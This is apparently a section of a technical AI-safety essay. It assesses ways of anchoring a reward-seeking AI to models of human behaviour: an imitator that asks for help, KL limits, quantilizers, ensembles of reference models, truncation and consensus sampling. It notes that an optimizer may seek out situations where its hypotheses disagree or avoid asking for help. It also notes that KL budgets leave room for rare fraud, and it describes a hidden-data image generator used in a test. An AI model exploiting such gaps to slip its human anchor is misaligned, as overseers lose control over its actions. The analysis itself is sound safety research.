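An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| (24/w(τ) + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since this is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at any fixed rate forever. It may still ask infinitely often. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, and the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

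The bound is too large to be useful. With two actions, w(τ) = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, it is about 5 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any real system will run without exceeding it.

The imitator did much better than that in a toy example, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered 531,441 hypotheses, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4 percent of the steps that required a decision. But the true policy was among the hypotheses, and four numbers were enough to describe each client's tastes.

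Cohen and colleagues cite the theorem as encouraging for an optimizer anchored to this imitator, but the theorem covers only the imitator acting alone. An optimizer may seek out situations where the hypotheses disagree. It may also avoid asking if any plan that ends without an action gets zero utility, which is one of their suggestions. So it remains uncertain how often an anchored optimizer would ask.

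There are other guarantees for agents that ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) treats each payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and looks for an agent that does almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. But Cohen and colleagues say theirs is the only such agent shown to keep its probabilities below the demonstrator's, which is the property an anchor needs.

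### What the guarantee costs

The imitator is intractable when it considers all computable hypotheses, because nobody can calculate the posterior weights, let alone the minimum. A shorter list makes it computable in principle, but the list may leave out the true hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that assuming the list includes it is often unrealistic, since any model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think a close approximation to τ would plausibly be enough if it also made the bad event unlikely. That may be right for an imitator, but it's doubtful for a KL-anchored optimizer, which could amplify a bad action that the approximation gives one chance in a million. Developers must also choose α without knowing w(τ), and there is no general method for estimating w(τ).

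Disagreement among the hypotheses uses up the optimizer's budget. In the three-hypothesis example, β_α's probabilities add up to 0.8, so even the closest policy that never asks diverges from β_α by −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. If every step were like this, a 10-nat budget would run out after about 45 steps. A quantilizer over whole plans has the same problem. After 20 such steps, only 1.2 percent of the probability remains, so with q = 0.1 the agent would have to ask or refuse at least 88 percent of the time. In the worst case, β_α gives every action zero probability, and no policy stays within any finite budget.

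Asking can also make rare actions more common, because the agent may take the action itself or ask a person who then takes it. If the imitator acts alone, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times its probability under τ. At θ = 0.2, this bound allows an increase by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 38 over 20 steps. The factor matters little once requests are rare.

Performance also suffers, because an optimizer that must stay close to human behavior can't use strategies that people would practically never use, including good ones. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an earlier agent built on the same principle, argues informally that a pessimistic agent could modestly exceed a human mentor.

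Finally, the anchor can't exclude what the demonstrators do, so the strongest guarantee is about things that people never attempt. Even with a perfect copy of τ, a 10-nat limit would allow a one-in-a-million fraud up to 76 percent of the time, and heavy-tailed harm would be as dangerous as before.

### Ensembles of reference models

An obvious way to approximate such a model is to train several networks separately and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose five networks give a harmful plan probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Their average is about 1 in 4,500, and a policy within a KL divergence of 10 nats from the average could carry out the plan every time. If the limit is measured from the minimum instead, the policy could still carry out the plan up to about 52 percent of the time. Using the minimum helps a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ much more. The quantilizer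 caps the density ratio at e¹⁰, so its worst case falls from carrying out the plan every time to doing so about 22 times in a million. An ensemble therefore works better with a cap on density ratios than with a KL limit.

The minimum helps only if at least one network gives the plan a suitably low probability. Networks trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse them where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all relevant hypotheses.

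Researchers have trained language models against several references at once, though for accuracy rather than safety. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. They couldn't solve for the exact optimum, so they used an approximation whose anchor is a weighted harmonic mean of the references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) later showed that the exact anchor is a weighted geometric mean. The table shows how much the two means differ when two equally weighted models disagree about an action.

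| Combination | Models give 1 in 100 and 1 in a million | Models give 1 in 100 and zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 in 500,000 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 in a million | 0 |

The harmonic mean is close to the minimum. If one of seven equally weighted models were exactly τ, a policy within 10 nats of their minimum would be within 10 nats of people. A policy within 10 nats of their harmonic mean, before any rescaling, would be within 11.9 nats of people. If developers instead limited the average of the seven divergences to 10 nats, the policy could be up to 70 nats from people.

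In these methods, however, the optimal policy rescales the combined probabilities to add up to one, so it withholds nothing and always acts, even when the models disagree completely. Suppose one model assigns 99.9 percent to one action, another assigns 99.9 percent to a different action, and each assigns its last 0.1 percent to the same strange action. The strange action is the only one with a nonzero probability under both models, so rescaling makes it certain. The pessimistic imitator would instead ask for help 99.9 percent of the time.

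Le and colleagues also stabilize training by clipping the other references so that they stay near the one used to start training. But if another reference gives an action far less probability than the first does, clipping would discard that warning. Le and colleagues tested two or three references and reported gains of up to 7 percent over ordinary DPO in predicting preferences.

A later test with more references was less favorable. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a half-billion-parameter model with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On one dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, outperformed every multi-reference method. On the other, which had longer responses, only one multi-reference method did better, by a margin that may be noise, and the original methods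 failed numerically within five batches. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference is mainly useful for checking grammatical coherence. That may be true for predicting preferences, but their accuracy measure wouldn't detect a rare, harmful behavior.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) takes the opposite approach to pessimism. It weights the KL penalty by the reference model's certainty, so the penalty is weaker where the reference model is unsure. This helped a small model explore in addition problems with more digits than it had trained on. For safety, the penalty should not weaken there, because a reference model is most likely to give inhuman behavior too much probability when it is unsure.

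Pessimism is more often applied to the reward model than to the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, which prevents over-optimization as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate the answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes uncertain answers in best-of-N sampling. These methods could help, but they don't change the reference model. No published experiment seems to have anchored a reward-seeking language model to the minimum of an ensemble of reference models and checked whether it stayed closer to human behavior.

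### Cutting off unlikely outputs

Truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, needs only one model. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove when it removes every token that has zero true probability. Suppose β never gives a token less than 1 − u times its true probability. Then all tokens other than a have a combined probability of at least (1 − u)(1 − τ(a)) under β, which leaves

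β(a) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)(1 − τ(a)) ≤ τ(a) + u.

If people never use a token, β gives it a probability of at most u, so a cutoff at u removes it. A policy anchored to the truncated model then could not use that token under any finite KL limit.

The condition is hard to meet. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* suggests about 0.0009 as a typical cutoff. For the proof to apply at that cutoff, the model would have to give every token at least 99.91 percent of its true probability, but the networks that LeBrun and colleagues tested badly underestimated the probability of rare sentences. If a model sometimes gives a token only half its true probability, the cutoff has to be 50 percent, which leaves at most one token.

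Truncation also removes things people do say, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. If it discards 0.1 percent of human probability at each step, only 14 percent of people's 2,000-token answers remain possible. It also applies to single tokens, while harm usually comes from whole plans. A cutoff of 0.0009 blocks a plan that begins with a token of probability 0.0005, but allows one that begins with two tokens of probability 0.02 each, even though their combined probability is only 0.0004.

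*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a truncated distribution as a KL target. The method removes the least likely tokens from the policy's own predictions, rescales the rest, and penalizes the policy for letting the probability of the remaining unlikely tokens, such as "wait" or "however", fall toward zero. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.2 percent, 2.7 points above earlier methods. But the target comes from the policy being trained, not from a model of people, and the penalty protects unusual tokens instead of forbidding them.

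### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines k models, assuming that at least s of them are safe but not knowing which. The algorithm draws a complete output from a randomly chosen model and computes that output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. It repeats this for up to R rounds and gives no answer if it accepts nothing.

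In each round, the algorithm returns a given output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability under the s safe models, whichever they are. Over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound has the same form as a quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm is the pessimistic imitator's minimum rule, except that it refuses instead of asking for help. Applied to hypotheses A, B and C, it takes each normal action 40 percent of the time and refuses 20 percent of the time.

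If a q-quantilizer used consensus sampling as its reference, its expected harm would be at most R/q times the average harm of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues don't test this, since their method has no reward to optimize.

The main obstacle is that even harmless models may overlap little on long outputs. If two models make a series of yes-or-no choices, one choosing yes 50 percent of the time and the other 52 percent, their distributions overlap by about 87 percent after 64 choices, 37 percent after 2,000, and 0.5 percent after 20,000. With three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.5 percent could require about 1,200 rounds to reduce refusals to 5 percent, and the risk bound would then be 1,200 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues note that models should overlap much more on short or tightly specified answers.

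The paper's main practical test of consensus sampling used an image generator. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the other embedded an invisible credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image one-third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the tampering source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to reject. It therefore provides no evidence about separately trained models.

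*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce refusals. When every round fails, its variant of the algorithm has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected candidates with the most agreement. The original proof doesn't cover such an answer because the algorithm has already rejected it.

Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by steering all the models toward one small model that is too weak to hide anything harmful. For a mathematical proof, the target could be the small model's own distribution restricted to valid proofs. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate, as with other pass/fail rewards. If the small model finds a valid proof once in a million tries, the guarantee therefore allows up to a million times the small model's risk.
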